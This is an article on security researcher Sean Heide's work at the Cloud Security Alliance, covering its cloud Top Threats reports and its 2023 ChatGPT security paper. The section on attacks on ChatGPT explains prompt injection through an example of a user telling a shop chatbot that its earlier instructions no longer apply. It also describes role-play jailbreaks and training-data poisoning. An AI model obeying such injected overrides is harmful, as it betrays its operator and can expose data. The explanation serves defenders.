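# Sean Heide: career and research at the Cloud Security Alliance

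## From Navy intelligence to the Cloud Security Alliance

Sean Heide is a security researcher and former US Navy intelligence analyst who was Technical Research Director at the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) in 2023 and 2024. CSA is a non-profit that publishes security guidance, training and certification for cloud computing and, since 2023, for AI. Heide's name comes up in AI security because he contributed to CSA's first paper on ChatGPT, in 2023, and CSA listed him among the leaders of one of its AI working groups. In these groups, volunteer experts write CSA's publications, led by co-chairs and supported by CSA staff.

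Cloud computing means renting computing resources over the internet instead of owning them. A customer may rent finished applications, a platform for building applications, or bare servers and storage. Generative AI systems learn patterns from large collections of text, images or other material and produce new material of the same kind on request. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model (LLM), a generative system for text and code.

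The public record on Heide consists mostly of short biographies, event listings, publication credits and one interview. Such biographies are usually based on text supplied by the subject or employer, so agreement between two of them is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources.

### Career

Heide spent eight years in the Navy as an expeditionary warfare intelligence analyst, according to Streetman (2023), in *Cyber Threats to the Technology Sector*. Expeditionary forces operate away from a navy's home bases, often on land, and their intelligence analysts study the threats they will meet there. Audra Streetman, a security strategist at the software company Splunk, wrote the profile to accompany her interview with Heide on Splunk's podcast, The Security Detail. Goldin (2024), in *Cloud Security Alliance Technical Research Director Joins the BIZDEVOPS Blog*, describes the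 same job but not how long Heide held it. Neither writer gives his rank, his unit or which years he served.

The two biographies differ on his education. Streetman describes a bachelor's and a master's degree "in information technology management with a specialization in cyber security" and names no university. Goldin says he earned a bachelor's in information technology and a Master of Science in Information Technology Management and Cyber Security, both from Colorado State University. Streetman most likely combined the two degrees into one phrase, since the master's degree is nearly the same in both versions. Neither biography gives graduation dates.

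In the interview, Heide said he developed an interest in computers in the Navy and got into cybersecurity "through college". CSA then hired him, "I think about five years ago. So in the middle of 2018." That is the best available date for his arrival, but he was recalling it with some uncertainty, and Splunk warns that its automatically generated transcript may contain errors. No CSA announcement of his hiring has surfaced to confirm it. It is also unclear from this account whether he had finished either degree by then.

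Heide was a Research Analyst at CSA on 27 January 2022, when he presented the webcast *Top Threats to Cloud Computing* (2022), on CSA's recurring rankings of cloud security problems. CSA's listing for his Seattle chapter talk, which has the same name and description, also gives his job title as Research Analyst. He held the same position at the time of another webcast of that name, which advertised a new Top Threats release for "later next month". If that release was the 2022 report, he still held this junior title shortly before it came out, but this is a guess because the webcast is undated.

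Heide was Technical Research Director by 20 September 2023, when The Security Detail published *Cloud Security featuring Sean Heide, technical research director at Cloud Security Alliance* (2023), the podcast episode on which Streetman's profile is based. He was therefore promoted in the twenty months after January 2022, but no source gives the year. Goldin used the same title on 23 September 2024. Heide's undated talk *Navigating the Top Cloud Threats* gives his title as "Research Technical Director", presumably the same post.

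Heide was a Technical Research Director at the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), but he did not head its research. A May 2024 copy of the *CSA Staff* page lists John Yeoh as Global Vice President of Research, Hillary Baron as Senior Technical Director for research, and Heide as one of several other research staff. In December 2023, Streetman described him as managing research portfolios on the implications and uses of ChatGPT, top threats, cloud change management and enterprise architecture (the overall plan of an organisation's IT systems). He also spent much of his time helping senior executives with security strategy. Goldin's description, nine months after Streetman's, included enterprise architecture, security policy, top threats and an initiative for chief information security officers, but not ChatGPT.

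No source dated 2025 or 2026 gives Heide's current job. The closest evidence is an April 2025 copy of the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Organizational Responsibilities* page, which still listed him as one of the working group's two leaders. It gave no job title for him, but listed the other leader, Alex Kaluza, as "Research Analyst, CSA". CSA was clearly not keeping the page up to date. For meetings in May and June 2025, the page still showed Heide's invitation to a series that had ended on 4 November 2024, beside a newer invitation that named no host, for a series starting on 20 January 2025.

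By August 2026, Heide was not listed on the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Staff* page. He probably left CSA after Goldin's notice of September 2024. The change of meeting invitation may reflect a handover around the end of that year, but colleagues pass meetings to one another for many reasons. No public source confirms a departure date or a new employer.

### The Cloud Security Alliance

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) grew out of a talk on emerging trends that Jim Reavis, a security entrepreneur, gave in November 2008 at a forum for security chiefs in Las Vegas, where he called for action to secure cloud computing. He and Nils Puhlmann then outlined a mission and strategy, and formally founded CSA in meetings with industry leaders in early December, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *History*. CSA announced itself publicly on 31 March 2009 as a not-for-profit that would promote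 good security practice in the cloud (Cloud Security Alliance, 2009). It formally launched in April at the RSA Conference, a large security industry gathering in San Francisco, so both 2008 and 2009 are defensible as the founding year. Reavis was still chief executive in August 2026.

CSA's three founding charter companies, PGP, Qualys and Zscaler, all sold security products. The membership has since widened to include large cloud providers, AI companies, start-ups, software vendors and the businesses that buy from them, and individuals can also join. CSA describes its research as vendor-neutral, meaning the content favours no supplier's products, but vendors still belong to the organisation and can sponsor its publications.

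CSA owes much of its standing to three products from its first two years. *Security Guidance for Critical Areas of Focus in Cloud Computing*, a white paper that volunteers prepared for the 2009 launch, advised customers and providers in fifteen areas, and CSA has updated it since. The Cloud Controls Matrix, which followed in 2010, lists controls, or specific safeguards such as restricting access and logging changes, and matches each to the corresponding requirements in other standards and regulations. A company that already follows one of those standards can use the matrix to find out which additional safeguards it needs for the cloud.

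CSA developed a questionnaire alongside the matrix, and Heide recommended it to Streetman's listeners. A customer gives it to a vendor before signing, and the vendor answers questions about topics such as identity, data storage, backups and reliance on other companies. The third early product, the Certificate of Cloud Security Knowledge (CCSK), also from 2010, is a credential for individuals. CSA bases its courses and certificates on its research, so a working group's paper can become teaching material.

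The Cloud Security Alliance has extended the same model to AI. It introduced an AI Controls Matrix in 2025 and launched CSAI, a separate charitable foundation for AI security and safety, in 2026. Both came after the last dated mention of Heide as a staff member.

### How CSA produces and credits its research

CSA has published a description of its research process since 19 March 2014, when it released *Research Lifecycle* (2014). The current version, *CSA Research Lifecycle* (2026), has six stages.

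A publication starts as a proposal from a working group or from anyone who writes in with an idea. CSA's research and executive staff vet it, and the relevant working group decides by consensus whether the subject matters enough to pursue. This takes one to four months. In the approval stage, which takes another one to four months, members of the group write or update a charter and project plan, and CSA's advisory groups review them.

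The third stage, which CSA calls "execution", is drafting. CSA calls for contributors, the project gets leaders and, where needed, subgroups, and the volunteers write a first draft through calls and shared documents. CSA now allows four to twelve months for this. The version of its *Research Lifecycle* available in 2024, while Heide was on staff, put the typical time at one to four months. The older figure is the better one for judging how quickly a paper from his period appeared.

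The draft then goes out for comment, first to the working group, then to CSA's advisory councils, and then to the public. This takes one to three months, including at least a week to incorporate the comments. CSA may also look for a sponsor during this stage. Copyediting, design and final approval by the research staff take another month, and members get the text at least a week before release. After release, CSA promotes the paper through webinars and talks and monitors its adoption. The 2026 timings add up to between eight months and two years from first proposal to publication.

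Most of the people in this process are unpaid. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Research* attributes the organization's research to "subject matter experts who volunteer for our working groups." Joining is free and requires no minimum time commitment, and newcomers may just listen, according to the Alliance's *Research Volunteers FAQ*. A typical group meets online twice a month for about an hour, and much of the work happens between calls. Keeping the groups moving is mostly the staff's job.

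No published description of Heide's own post has turned up. The closest substitute is the Cloud Security Alliance's advertisement for a *Junior Analyst, Research and GRC-Assurance*, which CSA's head of research and development circulated in *Research Analyst positions* (Hughes, 2025). The duties include managing working groups' activities, preparing minutes and action items, doing background research, and contributing to "technical content, reports, and white papers". The advertisement is only a rough guide, because the post is several levels below Heide's and was advertised after the period in question, but it does show that CSA expects its research staff both to run the groups and to write for them. There is direct evidence that Heide helped run one, as meeting invitations in his name for the AI Organizational Responsibilities group covered 26 fortnightly dates between November 2023 and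 November 2024. A director with several portfolios would presumably also have had a say in vetting proposals and approving final texts, though no source describes him doing either.

CSA credits these contributions separately. The acknowledgments in a Top Threats report (Cloud Security Alliance, 2022) list three co-chairs, twelve contributors, five reviewers and, under "CSA Global Staff", Heide and two graphic designers. The staff heading is broad enough to cover someone who laid out the pages or someone who wrote them.

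The same acknowledgments are slight evidence that Heide did not draft that report. All three co-chairs are listed again as contributors, so CSA was willing to credit one person in two roles, but Heide is not listed as a contributor. The evidence is only slight because CSA may list employees only as staff, even when they help write a report.

The Cloud Security Alliance's digital badge for volunteers, *CSA Research Lead Author 2024* (2024), defines a lead author as the person "responsible for drafting and developing research papers", who combines the group's input and works with the co-chairs and contributors. A staff credit has no such definition, and on its own it shows only that Heide was on the team behind a publication. Any claim that he wrote part of one needs further support, such as an author credit or his own account of the work.

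## Research and training on cloud security threats

Most of the CSA research that names Heide belongs to the Top Threats series, which CSA has published since 2010. Recent editions rank the eleven cloud security problems that practitioners consider most important. Between rankings, CSA publishes companion studies called Deep Dives, which compare the list with real breaches.

### How CSA makes a Top Threats report

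To choose the threats for the June 2022 "Pandemic Eleven" report, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) Top Threats working group started with the eleven from its 2019 report and added fifteen more through discussion. Members considered how much each of the 26 issues mattered to their own organisations and to others they knew, and the group cut the list to 19. Security professionals, mostly from outside the group, then rated each issue online from 1 ("very insignificant") to 10 ("very significant"). CSA averaged the ratings and kept the top eleven (Cloud Security Alliance, 2022).

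The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 703 experts for *Top Threats to Cloud Computing Pandemic Eleven* (2022). Its 2019 survey had 241 respondents, according to ADTmag's *CSA Dives Deep Into 'Egregious' Cloud Computing Threats* (2020). The 2022 respondents ranked weak management of identities, credentials, access and keys first, with an average score of 7.73. Insecure interfaces, including the APIs through which programs exchange requests, came second with 7.59, and misconfiguration third with 7.42.

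These averages measure how important respondents think a problem is, which may differ from how often it causes a breach. Only 0.03 points separated eighth place from eleventh in 2022. CSA's results table doesn't show how much individual ratings varied, but if their standard deviation was about 2 points, each average would have a standard error of about 0.08, so the order of the lower places could easily be due to chance. A high rank also doesn't prove that companies are neglecting a problem. When the 2024 edition came out, working group co-chair Michael Roza argued that familiar issues stayed near the top partly because organisations consider them so important.

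For a Deep Dive, the working group picks recent incidents and identifies the attacker in each, the threats from the ranking that were involved, the weaknesses, the technical and business damage, and the relevant safeguards from CSA's Cloud Controls Matrix. The *Egregious Eleven Deep Dive* of September 2020 covered nine incidents, at Capital One, Disney+, Dow Jones, GitHub, Imperva, Ring, Tesco, Tesla and Zoom. Together, they involved all eleven threats from the 2019 ranking.

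That is weaker support for the ranking than it sounds, because the authors chose the incidents and decided which threats applied. They also filled in details that companies had not disclosed with what they expected had happened. The result for IAM, the systems that control who or what may log in and what each account may do, is more informative. IAM safeguards were relevant in eight of the nine cases, although the 2019 respondents had ranked identity problems only fourth. The 2022 respondents ranked them first.

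### The Capital One breach

Capital One, an American bank, kept credit card applications in storage rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). It had misconfigured a web application firewall, a program that screens incoming web traffic. The attacker, a former AWS engineer, used this mistake to make the firewall send requests to an internal AWS service that outsiders could not reach directly. This technique is called server-side request forgery.

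The internal service gives each rented server information about itself, including temporary credentials for using other cloud services. The attacker obtained the firewall's credentials from this service. Capital One had given the firewall access to protected storage that it didn't need for its job, so the attacker could use the credentials to copy 106 million customer records, including about 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 linked bank account numbers. The 2020 study lists an estimated $150 million cost for notifying those affected and an $80 million regulatory fine.

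The study recommends sixteen safeguards for this case. The most important is probably the one on granting and reviewing credentials, which would have limited the firewall's permissions to what it needed. The attacker could still have stolen the credentials, but could not have used them to open the customer files. Limiting permissions would also have protected the files if the same credentials had been stolen another way, while correcting the firewall's settings would have blocked only this route.

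The Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Penetration Testing the Capital One Breach* is more sympathetic to the bank, describing the technique as novel and Capital One's chances of stopping it as slim. That is a reasonable defence for not foreseeing the theft of credentials, but a less convincing one for granting excessive permissions, which were a known kind of risk regardless of the technique. AWS later changed the internal service to prevent this type of request forgery.

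### Heide's part in the reports

CSA lists Heide as "Analyst" under staff in the 2020 study, separately from its ten lead authors and three key contributors. CSA's page for the study, which also acknowledges Heide, identifies lead author John Yeoh and contributor Frank Guanco as CSA employees. The page gives later job titles, but if Yeoh and Guanco were already on the staff in 2020, CSA credited employees for writing. Heide's staff credit therefore suggests that he supported the study without drafting its case studies.

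He did present it. In the webinar *CSA Seattle Chapter Presents*, Heide went through the nine breaches.

Heide was the only researcher on the staff list of the June 2022 report, but in the press release, Cloud Security Alliance (2022) quoted Yeoh and the working group's co-chair, Jon-Michael Brook, rather than him. It also named ExtraHop, a network security company, as sponsor and said sponsors have no added influence over the content.

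The next Deep Dive came out on 17 October 2023, four weeks after Heide's interview with Splunk. It covered eight incidents, including breaches at Okta, Uber, Dropbox and LastPass. CSA's page for it names no contributors, but Heide may well have taken part, since Streetman lists Top Threats among Heide's portfolios that year.

The evidence linking Heide to the 2024 report is stronger, but it is still not an authorship credit. Cloud Security Alliance (2024) quoted him in the press release as saying that attention to the leading threats helps organisations "better focus their resources". He did not comment on any particular threat. The acknowledgements on the page for Cloud Security Alliance's *Top Threats to Cloud Computing 2024* (2024) list four volunteers but not Heide. That list may be incomplete, because volunteers can ask for their profiles to be added.

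The webinar *Navigating the Top Cloud Threats* presents Heide's advice on using the research. According to its description, readers can use a Top Threats report's accounts of business damage, remedies and past cases to start identifying their own risks, though the report is not a framework in the traditional sense. This is a sensible use of the reports because the case material is more reliable than the exact order of the ranking.

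### His views and the survey results

Heide gave his own views on cloud security in the Splunk interview, where he agreed with the main findings of the 2022 Top Threats report. The listing for The Security Detail's *Ep. 8* (2023) links to that report. His agreement is unsurprising because he had worked on the report, so the later editions are a fairer comparison with his views.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
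|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed | 703 | more than 500 | 507 |
| Issues rated | 19 | 28 | 23 |
| Identity and access management | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| Insecure interfaces and APIs | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Misconfiguration and inadequate change control | 3rd | 1st | 5th |
| Insecure third-party resources | 6th | 5th | 3rd |

The newest edition, announced on 13 August 2026, ranks inadequate IAM first. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top Threats to Cloud Computing Survey Report 2026* (2026) attributes this to excessive permissions, poorly managed credentials, trust relationships between organisations' login systems, and the growing number of accounts that belong to software. Cloud Security Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Emerges as an Attack Enabler and Target* (2026) reports that attackers' use of AI entered the list in second place and the compromise of AI systems in sixth. THE Journal's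 *CSA Names Identity, AI Top Cloud Threats* (2026) gives inadequate IAM an average of 7.95, only slightly above the 7.91 for AI-enhanced attacks.

Heide told Streetman that "the end user is your number one barrier for security", whether a company's systems are in the cloud or on its own premises. Streetman connects this with his view that IAM is a leading concern. The surveys support that view, since IAM came first or second in all three editions. They do not show whether end users are the main weak point, because none of the ranked issues is specifically about end users. The 2022 report says that stronger central defences push attackers towards individual users' accounts, but its identity category also includes encryption keys and excessive permissions, which are mostly the work of administrators.

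THE Journal's *Human Factor Moves to Top Cloud Threat in Cloud Security Alliance Report* (2024) reasonably treated misconfiguration's rise to first place among cloud threats as a finding about human error. But the people who make such errors are often the engineers who set up cloud systems, not ordinary users.

The LastPass breach, one of the eight in the 2023 study, shows why it is hard to blame one group. In August 2022 attackers took a developer's credentials from a compromised computer and used them to copy source code from storage that the developer had permission to open but did not normally use, according to InsiderSecurity's *Unpacking the LastPass Hack* (2025). In October they compromised a senior engineer's computer and reached backups of customer data and encrypted password vaults. Both intrusions began with an employee's computer, as Heide's view would predict, but someone else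 had given the developer too much access.

By 2026 CSA was also warning about service accounts, automated bots and AI agents, which can build up broad permissions without the reviews that companies apply to human users' accounts. Heide's statement that the end user is "always" the key is too strong for these cases.

Heide worried that misconfiguration could occur when a department bought an application or cloud service without telling the security team. Nobody would then check its basic settings, and it might be left with weak passwords, missing access controls or no logging. Practitioners in the surveys also worried about misconfiguration, although it fell to fifth in 2026. The surveys did not test his explanation, because respondents rated the problem as a whole and not its causes.

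The closest separate issue in the surveys is limited visibility into cloud use, which ranked ninth in 2024 and dropped out of the top eleven in 2026. But THE Journal reports that the 2026 edition links unapproved AI tools to weak governance and accidental data disclosure, so purchases outside the security team's view are still a concern. Such purchases are only one source of misconfiguration; at Capital One, the misconfigured program was a security tool.

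Heide also argued that customers need to understand which security duties are theirs. The shared responsibility model divides these duties between a cloud provider and its customer. A provider normally protects its buildings and hardware, while the customer decides who may log in and what data to store. The division depends on the service. A customer renting a bare server usually has to update the operating system, whereas the provider of a finished application does that itself. Heide recommended using CSA's vendor-neutral version of the model alongside the versions that providers such as Microsoft publish. He also advised customers to examine the security of their vendors and their vendors' subcontractors.

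The later research supports this advice better than his claim about end users. Insecure third-party resources, a category that covers outside software and services, rose from sixth place in 2022 to third in 2026. SC Media's *CSA* reports that the 2025 Deep Dive, which covered eight more incidents, found failures of shared responsibility, poor identity management, and exposure through suppliers. CSA's page for that study does not name Heide. The Capital One case also supports the advice, since the 2020 study identified weaknesses both in the bank's settings and in the AWS service that provided the credentials.

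CSA has concluded from its rankings that concern is shifting from providers to matters under the customer's control. Denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic, and data loss at providers had both dropped off the list by 2022. CSA's press releases can make this trend look more recent than it is. In its 2024 release, CSA said the 2022 report had included these two concerns, but that report had already excluded them. Their absence reflects practitioners' priorities and does not prove that providers have solved the problems.

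### Other portfolios and training

The evidence for Heide's work on enterprise architecture, cloud change management and advice to security chiefs comes from Streetman's and Goldin's biographies rather than from publication credits. Goldin says Heide was "helping lead" the initiative for security chiefs, so he was not its only leader. CSA's page for the 2020 breach study lists Roza as a past co-chair of the enterprise architecture working group. Heide may have managed that group's work as a staff member, but Streetman and Goldin do not say what he produced for it.

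Cloud change management means controlling and recording changes to live cloud systems, so it overlaps with the Top Threats category of misconfiguration and inadequate change control. The 2022 report named change management among the practices that would distinguish the best-performing cloud organisations. There is no evidence that Heide wrote that passage.

Cloud Security Alliance's *CCSK v5 Contributors* lists Heide under "Staff" for version 5 of the Certificate of Cloud Security Knowledge, not among its developers, editors or reviewers. The staff list also includes graphic designers, web developers and an executive assistant, so it doesn't show what he contributed. He is one of only two people on it without a job title, which fits the other signs that he has left CSA.

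The Cloud Security Alliance's *CCZT Contributors*, which lists contributors to its certificate in Zero Trust, does not include Heide. Zero Trust is an approach to security in which no user or device is trusted automatically, even inside a company's own network. The list has no staff heading, so he could have helped with the certificate as a staff member without appearing there.

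## The 2023 paper on the security implications of ChatGPT

*Security Implications of ChatGPT* was CSA's first paper on the chatbot. CSA credits Heide as an author here and as staff on the Top Threats reports, so the evidence that he did some of the writing is stronger for this paper.

### Origin and authors

Jim Reavis, CSA's chief executive, proposed the paper on 31 January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Hi ChatGPT, please help Cybersecurity*, Reavis (2023) called for a white paper "in short order" and divided the subject into four parts: how attackers could use ChatGPT, how defenders could use it, how someone could attack ChatGPT itself, and how businesses could use it securely. The finished paper follows this plan.

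Reavis traced his interest to a 2021 talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, where researchers from Singapore's government showed that AI could improve phishing emails. He recalled that they had used ChatGPT, but it didn't exist yet, so they presumably used an earlier language model. He also said that he had asked ChatGPT for a first version of the white paper. It is unclear whether any of that text survived, but the paper includes many of ChatGPT's answers, several dated 21 March 2023.

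CSA released a draft for comment at the RSA Conference on 24 April 2023 (Cloud Security Alliance press release, 2023). That was twelve weeks after Reavis's post, which is fast for CSA. The final version followed on 2 August (Cloud Security Alliance, *Security Implications of ChatGPT* release page, 2023).

*ChatGPT的安全影响*, the Chinese edition (Seifried, Heide et al., 2023), contains the full text of the April draft. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) lists it under November 2023 and notes that chapters and volunteers produced the translation outside the usual research process. Its ratings match those in CSA's English slides, so it is a good guide to the draft, but the August version may differ in places.

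The Chinese edition lists ten authors, in order: Kurt Seifried, Sean Heide, Bogdan Filip, Vishwas Manral, Lars Ruddigkeit, Walter Dula, Eric E. Cohen, Billy Toney, Supro Ghose and Marina Bregkou. CSA's release page omits Ruddigkeit and puts Manral ahead of Filip, but Heide is second on both. Four of the ten (Seifried, Heide, Toney and Bregkou) worked for CSA.

Neither list shows who wrote which part. Heide's place after Seifried could reflect how much he wrote, his seniority or his role in organising the work. Some other evidence suggests he was closely involved. The Chinese edition has email links for only three authors, Seifried, Heide and Ruddigkeit, who may have been the contacts for comments. Heide also gave an interview about the findings to a news site for state and local government, and Route Fifty's *ChatGPT can rapidly build solutions for network defense* (2023) calls him an author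 and quotes him on what "we found".

In mid-2025, the Cloud Security Alliance's release page listed current CSA titles for Seifried, Toney and Bregkou but none for Heide, another sign that he had left by then.

### How attackers could use ChatGPT

The authors rated five uses of ChatGPT by attackers. CSA's slide deck for the conference, *Security Implications of ChatGPT* (2023), has the same ratings in English.

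| Use | Meaning | Impact | Likelihood | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Identifying the software a target runs | Low | High | Medium |
| Foothold assistance | Finding a first way into a system | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Reconnaissance | Gathering information about a target | Medium | Low | Low |
| Phishing | Writing deceptive emails | Low | High | Medium |
| Polymorphic code | Producing malicious code that changes its appearance | High | Medium | High |

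A grid in an appendix to the paper combines the impact and likelihood ratings into an overall rating. It is equivalent to counting low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, then adding the two. A total of 2 or 3 is a low risk, 4 is medium, and 5 or 6 is high. All five overall ratings follow this rule, including two that could otherwise have been medium: reconnaissance, where medium and low give low, and polymorphic code, where high and medium give high.

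In the appendix, "likelihood" measures how easy an attack is, which may differ from how often anyone attempts it. A high rating means that an attack needs no advanced knowledge or specialist tools. A low rating means that it needs advanced knowledge and that no public tools or known weaknesses are available to help.

By that definition, the low likelihood rating for reconnaissance looks wrong. The paper's example is asking Bing's chatbot for a list of banks in one US state and the names of their executives, which takes no expertise. A high likelihood would have made reconnaissance a high risk instead of a low one. The low impact rating for phishing is also doubtful. In one of the paper's examples for defenders, a phishing campaign may have exposed several employees' logins, and the damage from a stolen login depends on what the account can access.

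To test foothold assistance, the authors gave ChatGPT a code sample of more than 100 lines and asked it to look for vulnerabilities. ChatGPT correctly located a serious flaw, and in other samples it found weak password protection and failures to check user input. The authors took this as a sign of ChatGPT's potential for finding security flaws.

The evidence that ChatGPT can detect vulnerabilities is weaker than it first appears. One of the shorter code samples printed in the paper includes a programmer's comment that names the vulnerability. If ChatGPT was given the code as printed, it could have taken the answer from the comment. The reference list also links to a public collection of deliberately vulnerable code, so some of this material may have been in ChatGPT's training data. The paper reports no tests on code without vulnerabilities, which would have shown how often ChatGPT raised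 false alarms.

"Security Implications of ChatGPT" gave its highest rating to polymorphic code. Antivirus programs often recognise malicious code by known patterns, and polymorphic code avoids this by changing its form while doing the same thing. The paper cited researchers at the security company CyberArk, who had produced such code with ChatGPT. It argued that a few alternative methods for each step of an attack quickly produce many versions, since two methods for each of three steps already give eight. But it also said that OpenAI's changing safeguards seemed to be making this misuse harder.

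### How defenders could use it

The longest part of the paper describes thirteen uses for defenders. Most involve writing, translating or explaining technical material, such as scripts, configuration files, lists of software changes or searches through security logs. Others include scanning code for vulnerabilities, recognising AI-generated text and connecting an LLM to a company's monitoring system.

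In the paper's most practical example, several employees have opened a phishing email and the security team doesn't know whether anyone gave away a password. The authors asked ChatGPT for a query that would find the recipients' logins in the 30 minutes after the email arrived. They then asked it to translate the query into another query language for teams with different software. Heide used the same example in his interview with Route Fifty and said ChatGPT could produce an "almost accurate script" in minutes.

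The word "almost" matters because a query that misses some logins could leave a stolen account in use. The paper advises readers to check everything ChatGPT produces, but the authors did not always report doing so. When they gave ChatGPT the web address of some release notes and asked about security fixes, it returned a plausible list, which they printed without reporting a comparison with the notes. ChatGPT may never have read the page, since Route Fifty describes it as having information only up to 2021 apart from what users supplied.

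The paper rated the effectiveness of only five of the thirteen uses. Four got a medium rating, including explaining scripts and writing detection queries. The fifth, creating scripts and converting them between programming languages, got a low rating. Heide was more positive in the interview, where he emphasised that ChatGPT built usable code faster than an average employee.

One of the medium ratings, for fuzzing, is hard to justify. Fuzzing means testing a program by feeding it large numbers of unexpected inputs. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't fuzz the authors' code and suggested a specialist tool instead. The authors reasonably considered this advice useful to a beginner, but ChatGPT did not test the program.

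Many of the examples involve Microsoft products. Ruddigkeit has a Microsoft email address in the author list, so he may have contributed them, although no source confirms this. Teams using other software would have found these examples less useful.

Heide told Route Fifty that ChatGPT could have other uses, including comparing the effects of government policies, answering the public's questions and training staff. He also warned that "the potential for inaccuracy is actually very high", which is a serious problem if a government uses it to answer the public.

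### Prompt injection and other attacks on ChatGPT

Prompt injection is text crafted to make an LLM follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The paper's example is a support chatbot that someone uses for other topics. Suppose a shop sets up an LLM chatbot and instructs it to discuss only the shop's products. A customer then writes that the earlier instructions no longer apply and asks for help with a history essay, and the injection succeeds if the chatbot writes it.

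This is possible because the LLM receives the shop's instructions and the customer's message as one stream of text. It is trained to prioritize the shop's instructions, but nothing in the system strictly separates commands from material to process. The paper compares this to the standard design of computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory.

Reavis had already likened prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects, say, a name. The two attacks have similar causes, but the comparison makes prompt injection seem easier to prevent than it is. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. For LLMs, the authors could offer only two partial measures: marking off the data with special formatting, or putting it last with a note that it contains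 no instructions. They were unsure how well either would work, and pointed out that an attacker can imitate the formatting.

The shop in the example loses only what it costs to generate an essay. The damage could be much greater if its chatbot can look up customer records or issue refunds. The authors' concerns for the future included injections that expose a company's internal systems and data sources. They also expected attackers to run up costs by requesting enormous replies, prompt chatbots to make defamatory statements, and plant false material in training data. They weren't sure that a developer could ever remove such material from a trained model, and retraining might be expensive.

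The paper also discusses role-playing, in which users ask ChatGPT to play a character who ignores its rules. People usually call this jailbreaking. It overlaps with prompt injection, but a jailbreaker wants to get past the developer's restrictions on content, whereas the customer in the example overrides the shop's instructions to get something harmless.

Much of the rest of this part concerns ordinary internet security. The authors divided a conversation into four stages (connecting, choosing a chat, entering text and receiving the answer) and explained how an attacker might intercept or alter it at each one. Fake ChatGPT apps were a real danger in 2023, but fake apps and intercepted traffic threaten any online service.

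### Recommendations for businesses

OODA Loop's *The Cybersecurity Implications of ChatGPT* (2023) reproduces the paper's six recommendations in English:

1. Write a policy on acceptable use, train employees in it, and keep personal and other sensitive information out of AI tools.
2. Restrict access to authorised staff, with strong login checks.
3. Encrypt the connection between users and ChatGPT.
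4. Monitor and audit how employees use it.
5. Encourage employees to report security concerns.
6. Keep up with developments in AI security.

The second, third, fourth and fifth are ordinary security practice, and a company could apply them to its email by changing at most a word. The sixth is specific to AI, but its only instruction is to stay informed. The first has the most to do with LLMs, because employees may paste whole documents into a chatbot and the provider may use them to train its models. Even this is partly an old problem, and the paper mentions a similar leak through Google Translate.

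None of the paper's six recommendations is a specific defence against prompt injection. Restricting access keeps strangers out of an internal tool, but a public support chatbot has to accept messages from them. The recommendations are much better suited to companies whose employees use ChatGPT than to companies that build products with it, for which prompt injection is usually a bigger problem.

The comparison of three services that follows is more useful. The paper described ChatGPT as a research preview that OpenAI had not designed for businesses, and advised against entering sensitive data. Microsoft offered its new Bing chatbot for entertainment, without any warranty. Its Azure OpenAI service gave companies control over network access and encryption, and kept prompts for 30 days to provide technical support and investigate misuse. A security team could base a decision on these differences,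 although such terms soon go out of date.

The paper left detailed rules to a later one and promised a comprehensive usage policy. This was a sensible limit for a quick first publication, but a company looking for a ready-made policy in April 2023 would not have found one in it. That May, the security vendor Tenable recommended the 54-page draft in its news summary, *Cybersecurity Snapshot*, to teams struggling to decide what to allow.

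### Its judgements compared with the evidence of 2026

The paper contains expert judgement and worked examples, not measurements. Most of the examples report a single answer from ChatGPT, so they can show what it was able to do but not how reliably. The authors referred readers to Stanford University for systematic tests, but they explained "CRFM" as the "Comprehensive Real-World Fine-tuning Model" benchmark, when it is the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Inventing a name like this is a typical LLM mistake, though a person writing in a hurry could also have made it.

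The authors compared ChatGPT to an intern who is eager to help but sometimes lacks specialist knowledge. The comparison was reasonable at the time, because ChatGPT gave outdated answers, failed at complex calculations and left necessary lines out of short programs. Heide was more generous in his interview, comparing ChatGPT to "a full-time analyst at a fraction of the cost".

The intern comparison no longer fits the best models' ability to find vulnerabilities. In 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, nearly all of them without human help. Many were critical, and every major operating system and web browser had some. The model could also exploit such flaws when a user directed it to. Anthropic withheld most of the details because developers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws.

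The medium likelihood for foothold assistance is also out of date. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter who doesn't code, describes finding a flaw in a plugin for the website software WordPress that had more than 40,000 active installations. It took him six hours, using two free AI models to choose a target and learn what to look for. A third party confirmed the flaw within a day of his report.

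Otto had neither advanced knowledge nor specialist tools, which meets the paper's definition of a high likelihood. Raising the likelihood rating to high while leaving the impact at medium would make foothold assistance a high risk. His case involves only one flaw, and he reported it instead of breaking into anything. But criminals have been using AI for the next step too. In May 2026, Google announced the first known case of an attacker using AI to develop an exploit for an unknown flaw (Rowe, 2026, *Google Reports a First*). By November, Google had seen attackers use teams of AI agents in real intrusions (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*).

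These cases could still be exceptions, so broader statistics are more informative. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined vulnerability disclosure and exploitation figures and found that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation, and the types of flaws people discover.

None of this proves that the ratings were wrong for the ChatGPT of March 2023. The paper also anticipated some of the change, predicting that LLMs would become a standard part of vulnerability scanners. Its advice to check an LLM's output has held up better than the intern comparison. Otto notes that poor AI-generated bug reports are overwhelming the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

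CSA now treats the danger as much more urgent. On 14 April 2026 it published *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*, a briefing on preparing for AI models like Mythos. The SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation that worked on the briefing with CSA, warned that AI was cutting the time attackers need to exploit a new flaw from weeks to hours. Over a single weekend, more than 60 people contributed to the briefing and over 250 security chiefs reviewed it.

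## His role in CSA's generative AI research after the first paper

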